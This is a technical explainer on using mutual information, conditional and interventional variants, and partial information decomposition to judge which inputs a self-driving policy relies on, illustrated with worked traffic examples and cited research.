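# Mutual information between a driving agent's actions and its inputs as a measure of relevance

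## What is measured when an agent's actions are compared with its inputs?

A driving policy is a trained function that takes a vehicle's sensor and map data at one moment and returns a driving command, or a probability for each possible command. People who build or check such policies want to know which inputs matter to the commands. One approach is to log many moments of driving and compute the mutual information between each input and the command. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This approach is attractive for ranking inputs by relevance because it needs only a record of inputs and commands, not access to the inside of the network.

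### The observation and the action

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulator. A penalty during training also pulled the policy towards a small sample of human driving. Ten times per simulated second, each road user receives an observation of 1,124 numbers, written $O$, which is everything the policy takes in at that time step.

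| Block | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Own vehicle | 11 | Position of the goal (2), speed, width, length, whether it is colliding, type of road user, four training settings |
| Other road users | 31 × 7 = 217 | Relative position (2), width, length, relative heading (2), speed |
| Road | 128 × 7 = 896 | Midpoint of a road segment (2), length, width, orientation (2), type |

Few of these numbers are informative on their own. The simulator selects the 31 closest road users within 50 metres but orders them by an index rather than distance, so the same slot may hold the car ahead in one scenario and a cyclist behind in another. The width of a road segment is always 0.1 metres, and the simulator fills empty slots with zeros, so the width shows only whether a slot is filled. An analyst will therefore usually want to score groups of numbers, such as "the nearest vehicle ahead". A feature, written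 $X$, can be a single input or a named group like this.

The action, written $A$, can be discrete or continuous. The 2026 policy chooses how far to move forwards and sideways, and how much to change heading, over the next tenth of a second. It picks each from a finite list. These lists have 51, 51 and 127 values in the paper's account of the vehicle dynamics, though other passages mention 256 and 512. A continuous policy would return a real number, such as a steering angle of 3.27 degrees. Using discrete actions makes little difference to the driving. When Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues replayed logged human trajectories through the simulator, the average position error was 0.001 metres with continuous actions and 0.097 metres with 512 values per movement.

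Mutual information has an upper limit when an agent chooses from a finite set of actions. An earlier policy, from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025), picks one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering angles, and returns a probability for each of the 91 combinations. Uncertainty about its action, and therefore the action's mutual information with any input, cannot exceed $\log_2 91$, or about 6.5 bits. Continuous actions have no such limit, and their mutual information with an input can be infinite.

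The two policies also differ in memory. The 2025 policy receives input only from the current time step, while the 2026 network has a recurrent component that carries information forward from earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy in general as a function of the whole history of actions and observations. If an agent has memory, comparing its action with only the current observation leaves out any information it carried over from earlier steps.

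### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the entropy of its action is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a).$$

This is 0 bits for an agent that always does the same thing and 1 bit for an agent that brakes on half of all occasions, as far as an onlooker with no other knowledge can tell. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for an onlooker who knows the feature $X$. Mutual information is the difference between them:

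$$I(X;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid X).$$

*Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) illustrates the subtraction with a blindfolded agent. Suppose that a policy prescribes one action in four out of five equally common states and a different action in the fifth. An agent that cannot see which state it is in can only follow the overall frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the action. Without the blindfold the uncertainty is zero, so the mutual information between state and action is 0.72 bits. The mutual information is zero if the agent does the same thing in every state, or if it varies its actions but with the same probabilities in every state.

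MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* prove several properties of mutual information that matter when using it to rank inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent. A one-to-one change of units does not change it, so it is unaffected by the 2026 simulator's division of speeds by 100 metres per second. It is also symmetric, meaning that $I(X;A) = I(A;X)$. A vehicle's speed depends partly on its earlier braking, and mutual information does not distinguish whether speed influences the action, earlier actions influence the speed, or both.

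The mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. A yes-or-no input such as the collision flag therefore scores at most 1 bit, however strongly it affects the action when it switches on. An input that takes many values can score higher, which gives it an advantage when inputs are ranked in raw bits.

### A red light, worked through

Suppose that a traffic light is red half the time, and that an agent brakes with probability 0.9 on red and 0.1 on green. These are the joint probabilities:

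| | Brakes | Does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Overall the agent brakes half the time, so $H(A) = 1$ bit. An onlooker who sees a red light still has some doubt, since one time in ten the agent drives on. The entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$ has its own symbol, $h(p)$, and here it comes to

$$h(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

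A green light leaves the same doubt, so $H(A \mid X) = 0.469$ and

$$I(X;A) = 1 - h(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

The agent's response to the light can be modelled as a binary symmetric channel, a standard model of a noisy wire that flips each bit with a fixed probability. An agent that always obeyed the light would score 1 bit, and one that ignored it would score 0. This agent responds correctly nine times in ten but scores only about 0.53 bits, so the value is not a success rate. The value also doesn't distinguish good driving from bad. An agent that brakes on green with probability 0.9 and on red with probability 0.1 scores the same 0.53 bits, because its action is just as predictable from the light.

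### Several inputs at once

A real observation has many features, and a second one may add nothing to the first, or a great deal. Conditional mutual information measures the addition. For features $X_1$ and $X_2$,

$$I(X_2;A \mid X_1) = H(A \mid X_1) - H(A \mid X_1, X_2),$$

which is the further drop in uncertainty about the action when an onlooker who already knows $X_1$ learns $X_2$ as well. The chain rule then splits the information in both features into two steps:

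$$I(X_1,X_2;A) = I(X_1;A) + I(X_2;A \mid X_1).$$

If the brake lights of the car ahead came on exactly when the signal turned red, each of these features alone would score 0.53 bits. The pair would also score 0.53 bits, because the second feature gives no further information about the action. Adding the separate scores would give 1.06 bits, which is more than the action's entropy.

The sum of the features' separate scores can also be too low. Suppose a car on a two-lane road is equally likely to be in the left or the right lane, its exit is equally likely to be on either side, and the two are independent. The policy changes lane only if the car is on the wrong side for its exit. Knowing just the lane or just the exit leaves the chance of a lane change at one half, so each feature scores 0 bits alone. Knowing both determines the action, so together they score 1 bit. In the chain rule, the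 first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give an equivalent example with two coin flips, where one flip and the exclusive-or of both are independent until the other flip is known.

The rule extends to any number of features. The order in which the features are taken affects each one's share but not the total. The rule also extends to recurrent policies, where the information in the whole history equals the information in the current observation plus whatever earlier steps add.

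### The same network, different numbers

It is tempting to treat the 0.53 bits as a fact about the agent. It is a fact about the agent and the road together. Let the light be red a fraction $r$ of the time and leave the agent's responses as they were. It then brakes with probability $0.1 + 0.8r$, and

$$I(X;A) = h(0.1 + 0.8r) - h(0.1).$$

At $r = 0.5$, say in logs from a city centre, this gives 0.53 bits. In logs that are nearly all motorway, with a red light in one moment out of a hundred, it gives about 0.025 bits. The same network would brake for a red light just as readily, but red lights are too rare in these logs for the signal to explain much of the braking.

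Mutual information depends on how often each input occurs and on how the output responds to it. For a driving agent, the first of these is the state distribution, which is how often each observation occurs in the data. When the input is a single feature, the measure depends on the data more than the red-light example suggests, because the data also affect the second part. The network fixes the probability of each action given the full observation, but the probability of an action given only the speed of the car ahead, for example, is an average over everything else in the scene, and that average changes with the data. Inputs correlated with the feature also affect the measure through this average.

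The policy helps to produce the state distribution because, as Lu and colleagues note, the data in reinforcement learning depend on the agent's behaviour. In the 2026 experiments, policies trained without any human data finished their episodes in 38 steps on average, while policies trained with some took 64. Videos showed the first group driving very fast and swerving around other vehicles. Two such policies can start from the same scenarios and still generate quite different logs of speeds and distances. Speed may then score higher for one policy because its speeds vary more, even if both policies respond to any given speed in the same way.

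The measured mutual information also depends on how other road users behave. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested each policy among copies of itself, replayed human trajectories, and vehicles that follow a simple car-following rule, and each setting has a different state distribution. A value in bits therefore needs a description of the log it was computed from, and two networks are best compared on the same set of observations.

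### Three meanings of "relevant"

An input can be called relevant in at least three senses. It may be statistically dependent on the action, so that knowing one helps predict the other. The policy may rely on it, so that changing that input alone changes the policy's output. Or the task may require it, so that no policy could do as well without it. Mutual information between an input and an action measures statistical dependence, and a single agent can have an input that is relevant in this sense but not in one of the others, or the reverse.

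The 1,124-number observation contains no traffic lights, so the policy cannot rely on them directly. But when the policy drives among replayed human trajectories, the humans ahead of it stop at red lights and it has to slow down behind them. An analyst with the signal data would probably find positive mutual information between the colour of the light and the policy's braking.

By contrast, the four training settings in the same observation have exactly zero mutual information with the action, because Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues kept them constant throughout, and a constant cannot reduce uncertainty about the action. The network still receives these settings and might well drive differently if someone changed them.

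Whether the task needs an input depends on how one defines the task. The reward here was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, with no penalty for running a red light. Information about a traffic light would therefore help with this task only if it helped the agent avoid crashes, though the agent would need it to drive legally.

Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, measured an indirect statistical dependence between agents' actions and a variable the agents had not observed. Their simulated agents search ten locations for a treasure and stop once they find it, so no searching agent knows where the treasure is. But because the agents remember which locations were empty, an agent's choice of location still carried about 0.042 bits of information about the treasure's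 position.

### How much information a task needs

The idea of relevance to a task has an information measure of its own. In 2006 Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, building on a 2001 paper by Polani and others, started from the principle that information about the world is relevant to an agent only if it can guide the agent's actions. They defined relevant information as the smallest mutual information between state $S$ and action $A$ that any optimal policy can have:

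$$I(S;A^*) = \min_{\text{optimal policies}} I(S;A).$$

If one action is best in every state, the minimum is zero because the agent can act without observing the state. If every state requires a different action, the agent must identify the state exactly, and the minimum equals the state's entropy $H(S)$.

Relevant information is defined as a minimum because an optimal policy can make distinctions that the task does not require. One of Polani and colleagues' examples can be adapted to a two-lane road. Half the time an obstacle blocks the left lane, and half the time both lanes are equally good. A driver who keeps right when there is an obstacle and picks a lane at random when the road is clear has a mutual information of about 0.31 bits between road and action. A driver who always keeps right does equally well with 0 bits, so the relevant information is 0. An analyst who measured the first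 driver would find a real dependence on the obstacle that the task did not require.

Because the definition requires strict optimality, it also counts information that barely improves the payoff. In a quiz show with two doors, one hiding 100,000 units of prize money and the other nothing, choosing correctly takes 1 bit. If the second door hides 99,999 units instead, the definition still requires 1 bit, to gain a single unit. Polani and colleagues therefore let the agent accept a lower payoff in order to use less information. Salge and Polani write the result as a function of the performance level $u$, which gives the least mutual information among all policies whose average payoff is at least $u$.

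An agent can sometimes use much less information and succeed almost as often. The 2006 paper models a colony of cells that must grow to a certain size before it can reproduce, and that decides at each step how many cells to stake on risky growth. In one setting, the optimal policy used about 4.84 bits per decision and succeeded with an average probability of about 0.28. A softer policy used 1.73 bits, nearly two thirds less, and succeeded with probability 0.27.

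Relevant information is a total for the whole state and does not show how much each feature contributes. Computing it also requires a search over policies, which is feasible for a colony with about a hundred possible sizes but much less feasible for a driving agent with 1,124 mostly continuous inputs. It is easier to estimate the mutual information between the driving agent's actions and inputs under the one policy that training produced. That value may be above the task's minimum if the policy responds to differences that don't matter, or below it if the policy ignores differences that matter for better driving.

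## What can a high or a low value say about the inputs an agent relies on?

An agent relies on an input if changing that input alone would have changed its action, but a log of inputs and actions does not show whether it would have. Mutual information can be high for an input that the policy ignores and close to zero for one that determines the action.

### High values for inputs that the policy ignores

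Suppose a policy sets its acceleration from one input and adds a little random noise:

$$A = X_1 + \text{noise}.$$

Let $X_1$ be the speed of the car ahead, rescaled to a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 0.25. The observation also contains $X_2$, the speed of the next car along, rescaled in the same way. Cars in traffic tend to speed up and slow down together, so $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. The policy gives $X_2$ no weight, so replacing it with any other number would leave the acceleration unchanged.

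If all these quantities are Gaussian, the mutual information between two of them depends only on their correlation $\rho$:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

The action has a variance of 1.25. Its squared correlation is $1/1.25 = 0.8$ with $X_1$ and $0.81/1.25 = 0.648$ with $X_2$, which gives

$$I(A;X_1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.2 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(A;X_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 0.352 \approx 0.75 \text{ bits}.$$

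The ignored input therefore scores about two thirds as much as the input that sets the acceleration.

The ranking is at least in the right order here. If a memoryless policy uses only $X_1$, then $X_2$ cannot score higher than $X_1$, because the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ carries exactly as much information about the action as $X_1$ alone, and $X_2$ cannot carry more than the pair. This guarantee no longer holds once the policy uses two inputs. Suppose the policy sets acceleration to the lead car's speed minus the agent's own speed, plus the same noise, and the two speeds are independent with a variance of 1 each. Suppose the observation also includes their difference as a separate input, which the network does not use. Each speed then scores about 0.42 bits, while the unused difference scores about 1.58 bits.

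An analyst might not mind this, since the policy computes the difference internally. But it matters if the question is about sensors, because a fault in either speed sensor would affect this agent's driving, and a fault in the sensor that reports the difference would not.

### Past actions that return as inputs

An agent's earlier actions are another source of false relevance, because they affect what it observes later. Take a policy that brakes whenever the light is red and accelerates whenever it is green. The light is red half the time and changes every 30 seconds on average, and the agent acts ten times per second. Suppose the observation also includes the agent's previous action, which the policy ignores. The previous action matches the current one except when the light has just changed, which happens in about one step in 300. Its mutual information with the current action is therefore

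$$1 - h(1/300) \approx 0.97 \text{ bits},$$

almost as much as the 1 bit that the light carries. Shorter time steps bring the two values even closer together.

An agent's own speed can predict its action even if the network ignores speed, though this is less obvious than it is for an input labelled "previous action". In the planner that *MAP* (2025) describes, the vehicle's own speed and acceleration are calculated from the differences between its successive positions, so they record how it has just been moving. If the agent has been braking for three seconds, its speed is low or falling, and it will probably brake in the next tenth of a second too.

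A high value for such an input can also indicate that the agent actually relies on it. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that driving policies given their previous actions as inputs could rely too much on them and too little on other features. Replacing those actions with random noise early in training did not solve the problem, and policies still performed worse with the previous actions as inputs than without them. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) treats the vehicle's own status as a shortcut in planners that map sensor data to a trajectory. Its design makes one driving decision from the scene without taking that status as a direct input, makes another that includes it, and then merges the two.

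In the example above, a policy that uses the light would be hard to tell from one that mostly repeats its last action. Their logs would differ mainly in the few steps after the light changes, and the mutual information between the previous action and the current one would be close to 1 bit for both.

### A measure without a direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so a high value between an action and a state variable may mean that the agent responds to the variable or controls it. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) interprets the mutual information between states and actions as how much knowing the state helps predict which action the agent will select. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the same quantity to find the variables an agent can control.

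In one study, the agent was a simulated robot arm that picks up an object. The study estimated the mutual information between the arm's action and each of six state variables, and classed a variable as controllable if that mutual information was relatively high.

| State variable | Mutual information with the action |
|---|---|
| Gripper position | 0.202 ± 0.142 |
| Gripper velocity | 0.048 ± 0.043 |
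| Object velocity | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| Object rotation | 0.018 ± 0.054 |
| Object rotational velocity | 0.006 ± 0.018 |
| Object position | 0.000 ± 0.001 |

The gripper's position ranked highest, so they labelled it controllable. The object's position ranked lowest, and they labelled it a potential goal, something the agent should learn to control. Someone looking for relevant inputs could take the same table to mean that the arm responds to its gripper's position and ignores the object's.

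The right interpretation depends on whether each action is paired with the state before or after it, which the paper does not specify. Its estimates come from "a batch of random rollout trajectories", which could mean that the arm moved at random or that the researchers picked recorded trajectories at random. If each action was random and independent of earlier ones, the preceding state could carry no information about it, and the value for the gripper's position would have to come from later states. If a trained policy chose the actions, its responses to the state could contribute too. The error margins are also wide, and the values for gripper velocity and object velocity are barely distinguishable. A successor, *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021), omits this table and relies on the designer to separate the agent's own state from its surroundings.

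Formal measures of control specify the timing. Empowerment, which Klyubin and others introduced in 2005, is the greatest mutual information that a sequence of actions can have with the state that follows it. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\max_{p(A_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t),$$

where $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$. The formula pairs actions with a later state and takes the current state as known.

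An analyst interested in responses should pair each action with the observation that came before it. This is necessary but does not remove the influence of earlier actions, as the traffic light example shows. *Directed information*, which Massey introduced in 1990, goes further by working with whole sequences. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use a result that splits the total between observations and actions into two parts:

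$$I(O_{1:n};A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(A_{1:i-1};O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

The first sum is the information that flows from observations to actions, and the second is the information from actions to later observations. If the previous action is treated as the only observation, the first sum is zero, because the earlier actions are already known. All the mutual information between the previous-action input and the agent's actions then counts as an effect of the agent on its input, which is correct for the policy that reads the light.

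Directed information gives the wrong answer for a policy that relies on its previous action. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent whose actions depend only on its past actions scores zero in the direction from observations to actions. They also show that every agent scores zero in a deterministic environment, where earlier actions fix each new observation. In a simulator that always starts from the same scene and has no randomness, even the most responsive driver would score zero. Directed information also doesn't solve the problem of correlated inputs. If the two cars' speeds in the Gaussian example were drawn afresh at each step, the ignored speed would still score 0.75 bits per step.

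### Low values for inputs that work in combination

The way an observation encodes distance can also make a decisive input look irrelevant, as synergy did with the car's lane and exit. Suppose an agent brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 50 metres, but observes only the two cars' absolute positions along the road. Its own position is equally likely to be anywhere along 1,000 metres, and the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 metres, independently of the agent's position.

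The agent brakes half the time, so its action has 1 bit of uncertainty. Its own position carries 0 bits about whether it brakes, because the gap is just as likely to be short at one point on the road as at another. The lead car's position carries about 0.04 bits, all from the ends of the road. For example, if the lead car is at the 30-metre mark, the gap must be under 50 metres, so the agent must be braking. If the lead car is between the 100-metre and 1,000-metre marks, its position gives no information about the gap. On a road ten times as long, the value would fall to about 0.004 bits. The two positions together determine the gap, so they carry the full 1 bit.

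The policy relies on both inputs, since moving either car far enough changes whether the agent brakes. But ranking inputs by their individual mutual information with the action would put both near the bottom, below a previous action that the policy ignores.

An analyst can avoid this problem by replacing the lead car's absolute position with the gap, which carries 1 bit on its own. The agent is unchanged, and the observation as a whole still carries 1 bit. A change that combines two features can let one feature carry information that previously required both, whereas a change of units cannot. The simulator of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues uses relative positions, but the planner in *MAP* receives the vehicle's global position and heading.

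### Low values for inputs that are rarely active

A pedestrian steps into the road in 0.1% of time steps. An input that records whether a pedestrian is present can score no more than its entropy,

$$h(0.001) \approx 0.0114 \text{ bits},$$

however decisive the pedestrian is. This is about a sixty-sixth of what the ignored speed scored in the Gaussian example.

Even this ceiling is optimistic, because the pedestrian input reaches it only if the action reveals whether a pedestrian is there. If the agent also brakes in 10% of the time steps without a pedestrian, the input scores only about 0.0033 bits, even though the agent brakes for every pedestrian.

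A partial remedy is to look at the terms of the average separately. The *pointwise* information between a particular input value $x$ and a particular action $a$ is

$$i(x;a) = \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)},$$

and its average over the log is the mutual information. Pointwise values can be negative. In the red-light example, an agent that brakes on red gives $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.85$ bits, while one that drives on gives $\log_2(0.1/0.5) \approx -2.32$ bits, because the light pointed towards the other action. Weighting the two by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the familiar 0.53 bits.

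For a rare event, it helps to average only over the actions taken when the event occurs. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use a quantity of this type, which they call specific information and which is never negative. For the input value $x$ it is

$$I(X{=}x;A) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\log_2\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}.$$

The value for "pedestrian present" is about 3.3 bits, and the value for "no pedestrian" is almost zero. Their weighted average is only 0.0033 bits because the 3.3 bits get a weight of one in a thousand. An analyst who lists the specific values alongside the average can therefore find rare inputs that a ranking by average would place near the bottom.

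But specific information also depends on how often the agent takes the action for other reasons. If the agent braked in half of all other time steps, the pedestrian's value would fall from 3.3 bits to about 1 bit, even though the agent responded to pedestrians in the same way. Specific information also doesn't distinguish inputs the policy uses from inputs correlated with them. A warning beacon that flashed exactly when a pedestrian was present would also score 3.3 bits, whether or not the policy used it. The measure can miss synergy too. In the braking example, the agent's own position has a specific information of zero at every point on the road.

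The amount of data is a practical limit. At ten time steps per second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, of which about 36 would include a pedestrian. All 36 could come from one encounter lasting less than four seconds, and anything else unusual about that moment would look just as informative about the agent's actions.

### Dividing the information among features

Redundancy and synergy distort single-feature scores in opposite directions, so it would be useful to measure each of them separately. Williams and Beer proposed a way to do this, called *partial information decomposition*. For two features, it divides their joint information about the action into a redundant part that either feature provides, a unique part for each feature, and a synergistic part that only the pair provides:

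$$I(X_1;A) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$
$$I(X_2;A) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;A) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so mutual information alone does not generally determine the parts. It does determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, an older measure called *co-information*. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that researchers traditionally used this one number to measure both. A value near zero could mean that neither is present or that the two cancel out.

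If no part can be negative, the equations are sometimes enough to determine the parts. In the absolute-position example, the agent's own position carries 0 bits, so the redundant part must be zero. About 0.04 bits are unique to the lead car's position, and the remaining 0.96 bits are synergy. In the Gaussian example, the ignored input adds nothing to the input that the policy uses, so 0.75 bits are redundant and 0.41 bits are unique to the used input.

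In other cases one of the parts needs its own definition. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by finding how much information each feature provides about each possible action, keeping the smaller amount for each action, and averaging over actions. Suppose an agent brakes if the light is red and steers left or right according to its route, and the light and the route are independent, each with two equally likely outcomes. Each feature carries 1 bit about the command, and together they carry 2 bits, so intuitively nothing is redundant. But each feature narrows four equally likely commands down to two, which is 1 bit of information about every command, so the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the light and the route rule out different commands.

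This is a driving version of an objection that *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) traces to Harder and others, who developed an alternative in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). In 2014 Bertschinger and others proposed starting from unique information instead. They defined the unique information in $X_1$ as the smallest value of $I(X_1;A \mid X_2)$ over all joint distributions in which each feature, taken separately, has the same relationship with the action as in the data. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026).

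The two definitions can disagree even in simple situations. Suppose the road is equally likely to be clear, blocked on the left or blocked on the right, and the agent has a separate obstacle detector for each side. The agent drives on when the road is clear, steers right when the left is blocked, and steers left when the right is blocked. This is a version of one of Williams and Beer's examples. The table shows how each definition divides the information in both cases, in bits.

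| Situation | Definition | Redundant | Unique to each feature | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and route | 2010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Light and route | 2014 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two obstacle detectors | 2010 | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two obstacle detectors | 2014 | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 |

The detectors have some synergy under Williams and Beer's definition, because confirming that the road is clear takes both, but none under the 2014 definition. An analyst could therefore report from the same log either that the detectors work partly in combination or that they do not.

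Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can combine all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: its parts are never negative, they stay the same when someone relabels the values, and they obey a chain rule for the target. For a driving agent, the chain rule would make redundancy about the whole command equal to redundancy about steering plus redundancy about acceleration once the steering is known.

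A full decomposition has four parts for two features, 18 for three and 166 for four, so decomposing 1,124 inputs this way is infeasible. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that the 2014 definition does not extend to a non-negative decomposition of Williams and Beer's type for more than two features. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the list of parts itself is the problem. For three or more features, they constructed two systems with identical parts but different total information.

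Even with an agreed definition, one could not tell from the logs which of two redundant inputs a policy uses. If the brake lights ahead always come on exactly when the signal turns red, a policy that reads the signal and one that reads the brake lights can produce identical logs, and any decomposition of those logs would then give the same result for both.

### Which conclusions are valid

Positive mutual information between a single feature and the action shows that the agent relies on the feature if the feature is independent of everything else that affects the action, including the other inputs and any memory the policy has. If the policy ignored the feature, its action would depend only on things independent of it, and the mutual information would be zero. Ordinary driving data rarely meet this condition, but an experimenter can create it by setting the feature at random.

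If the policy has no memory, positive mutual information between its actions and the whole observation means that its action probabilities vary with what it observes. A value of zero means that these probabilities are the same for every observation in the data, though the policy might still respond to observations outside the data.

A ranking can also disprove a claim that a memoryless policy uses only one particular feature. If the claim were true, no other feature in the same observation could carry more information about the action, so a higher value for another feature shows that the claim is false. When the values are estimates, the difference has to be larger than the estimation error.

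A low value for one feature means only that the feature, taken alone, gives little information about the action on average in that log. To show that a memoryless policy doesn't rely on the feature, one must show that the feature adds no information about the action once all the other inputs are known. The feature must also vary while those inputs stay the same, because a constant feature or an exact duplicate of another input adds no information even if the policy relies on it.

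## Which versions of the measure separate reliance from correlation?

The mutual information between one feature and the action reflects both the policy's response to that feature and its responses to everything correlated with it. An analyst can separate the two either by conditioning on all the other inputs or by setting the feature at random, which breaks the correlation.

### Taking the other inputs as known

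Let $X_i$ be the feature of interest and $O_{-i}$ the rest of the observation. The conditional mutual information $I(X_i;A \mid O_{-i})$ measures how much the feature tells an onlooker about the action $A$ when the onlooker already knows every other input. If it is positive, the policy relies on the feature, provided that the action depends on the world only through the observation. A memoryless policy with fresh randomness at each step meets this condition. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines policies this way.

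To prove the claim, suppose that the policy ignores $X_i$. Its output $\pi(a \mid x_i, o_{-i})$ is then some function $g(a \mid o_{-i})$ of the other inputs. Because nothing outside the observation affects the action, this is also the probability of the action in the log for an onlooker who knows the whole observation. An onlooker who doesn't know $X_i$ has to average over its possible values:

$$p(a \mid o_{-i}) = \sum_{x} p(x \mid o_{-i})\, g(a \mid o_{-i}) = g(a \mid o_{-i}).$$

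If the policy ignores $X_i$, learning $X_i$ doesn't change the probabilities of the agent's actions once the other inputs are known, so the conditional mutual information is zero. A positive value therefore rules out a policy that ignores $X_i$.

In the Gaussian example, the lead car's speed $X_1$, which sets the acceleration, provides 0.41 bits of information about it beyond what the next car's speed $X_2$ provides. The agent ignores $X_2$, which provides no information beyond $X_1$. Conditioning also detects inputs that are informative only in combination. The car's lane and its exit each provide 1 bit about the action when the other is known, although neither provides any on its own.

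The proof fails if something outside the observation links the feature to the action. Suppose a recurrent policy obeys the traffic light it saw one step ago and ignores the current one. The light rarely changes between steps, so the current light would score about 0.97 bits even with all the other current inputs known. Including the network's stored memory among the other inputs fixes this. A similar problem arises when a log pools several versions of a network, because a vehicle's speed may reveal which version is driving. It also arises when exploration noise persists over several steps, because the previous action then gives information about the current noise.

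### Why a value of zero doesn't rule out reliance

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give an example in which conditioning hides a complete dependence. A source produces a random bit, two intermediate variables copy it, and an output copies the first of them. The first intermediate variable determines the output, but their mutual information conditional on the second is zero, because the second already reveals the bit. For the same reason, a signal that the policy reads scores zero conditional on the brake lights ahead if the lights always match it.

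An inexact copy has a milder version of this effect. If the correlation between the two speeds in the Gaussian example is $\rho$, the conditional value for the lead car's speed is

$$I(X_1;A \mid X_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.25 + (1-\rho^2)}{0.25}.$$

For the same policy, this version of the measure is 1.16 bits when the speeds are independent, 0.41 bits when their correlation is 0.9, and about 0.06 bits when it is 0.99.

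A large observation makes this problem more likely. An analyst who knows the other 1,123 numbers could probably predict the midpoint of one road segment very accurately from its neighbours, so that segment would score close to zero even if the policy used it to steer. Scoring the road ahead as one group avoids this, but the problem remains when two groups carry the same information.

### Setting the feature at random

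Ay and Polani propose an alternative measure, *information flow*, based on Judea Pearl's causal theory, which distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value. They compare the approach to tracking a river's flow by adding a dye that does not occur in it naturally. If someone injects noise that is independent of everything else into one part of a system, any information about that noise elsewhere must have come from the injection. They prove that if the information flow from one variable to another is positive, a chain of causes leads from the first to the second.

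To compute interventional mutual information for a driving policy, the analyst replaces the feature with a random draw from its distribution in the log, independently of the other inputs, and calculates the mutual information between the draw and the resulting action. In the Gaussian example, it is 1.16 bits for the lead car's speed and 0 for the next car's.

It matters whether the other inputs are known in this calculation. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that an input to an exclusive-or can have zero information flow to the output when the other input is unknown. Setting the car's lane at random, for example, gives 0 bits if the exit is unknown and 1 bit if it is known. The version with the other inputs known is

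$$\sum_{o_{-i}} p(o_{-i}) \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, o_{-i}) \log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid x, o_{-i})}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi(a \mid x', o_{-i})}.$$

The version that conditions on the other inputs can never be lower than the version that doesn't, because the random feature is independent of those inputs. The table uses the conditional version and gives all values in bits. Its signal rows use the agent from the red-light example, which ignores brake lights that always match the signal.

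| Input | Does the policy use it? | Single-feature | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed ($X_1$) | Yes | 1.16 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| Next car's speed ($X_2$) | No | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal | Yes | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Matching brake lights | No | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exit | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the interventional values are positive for every input that the policy uses and zero for every input that it ignores.

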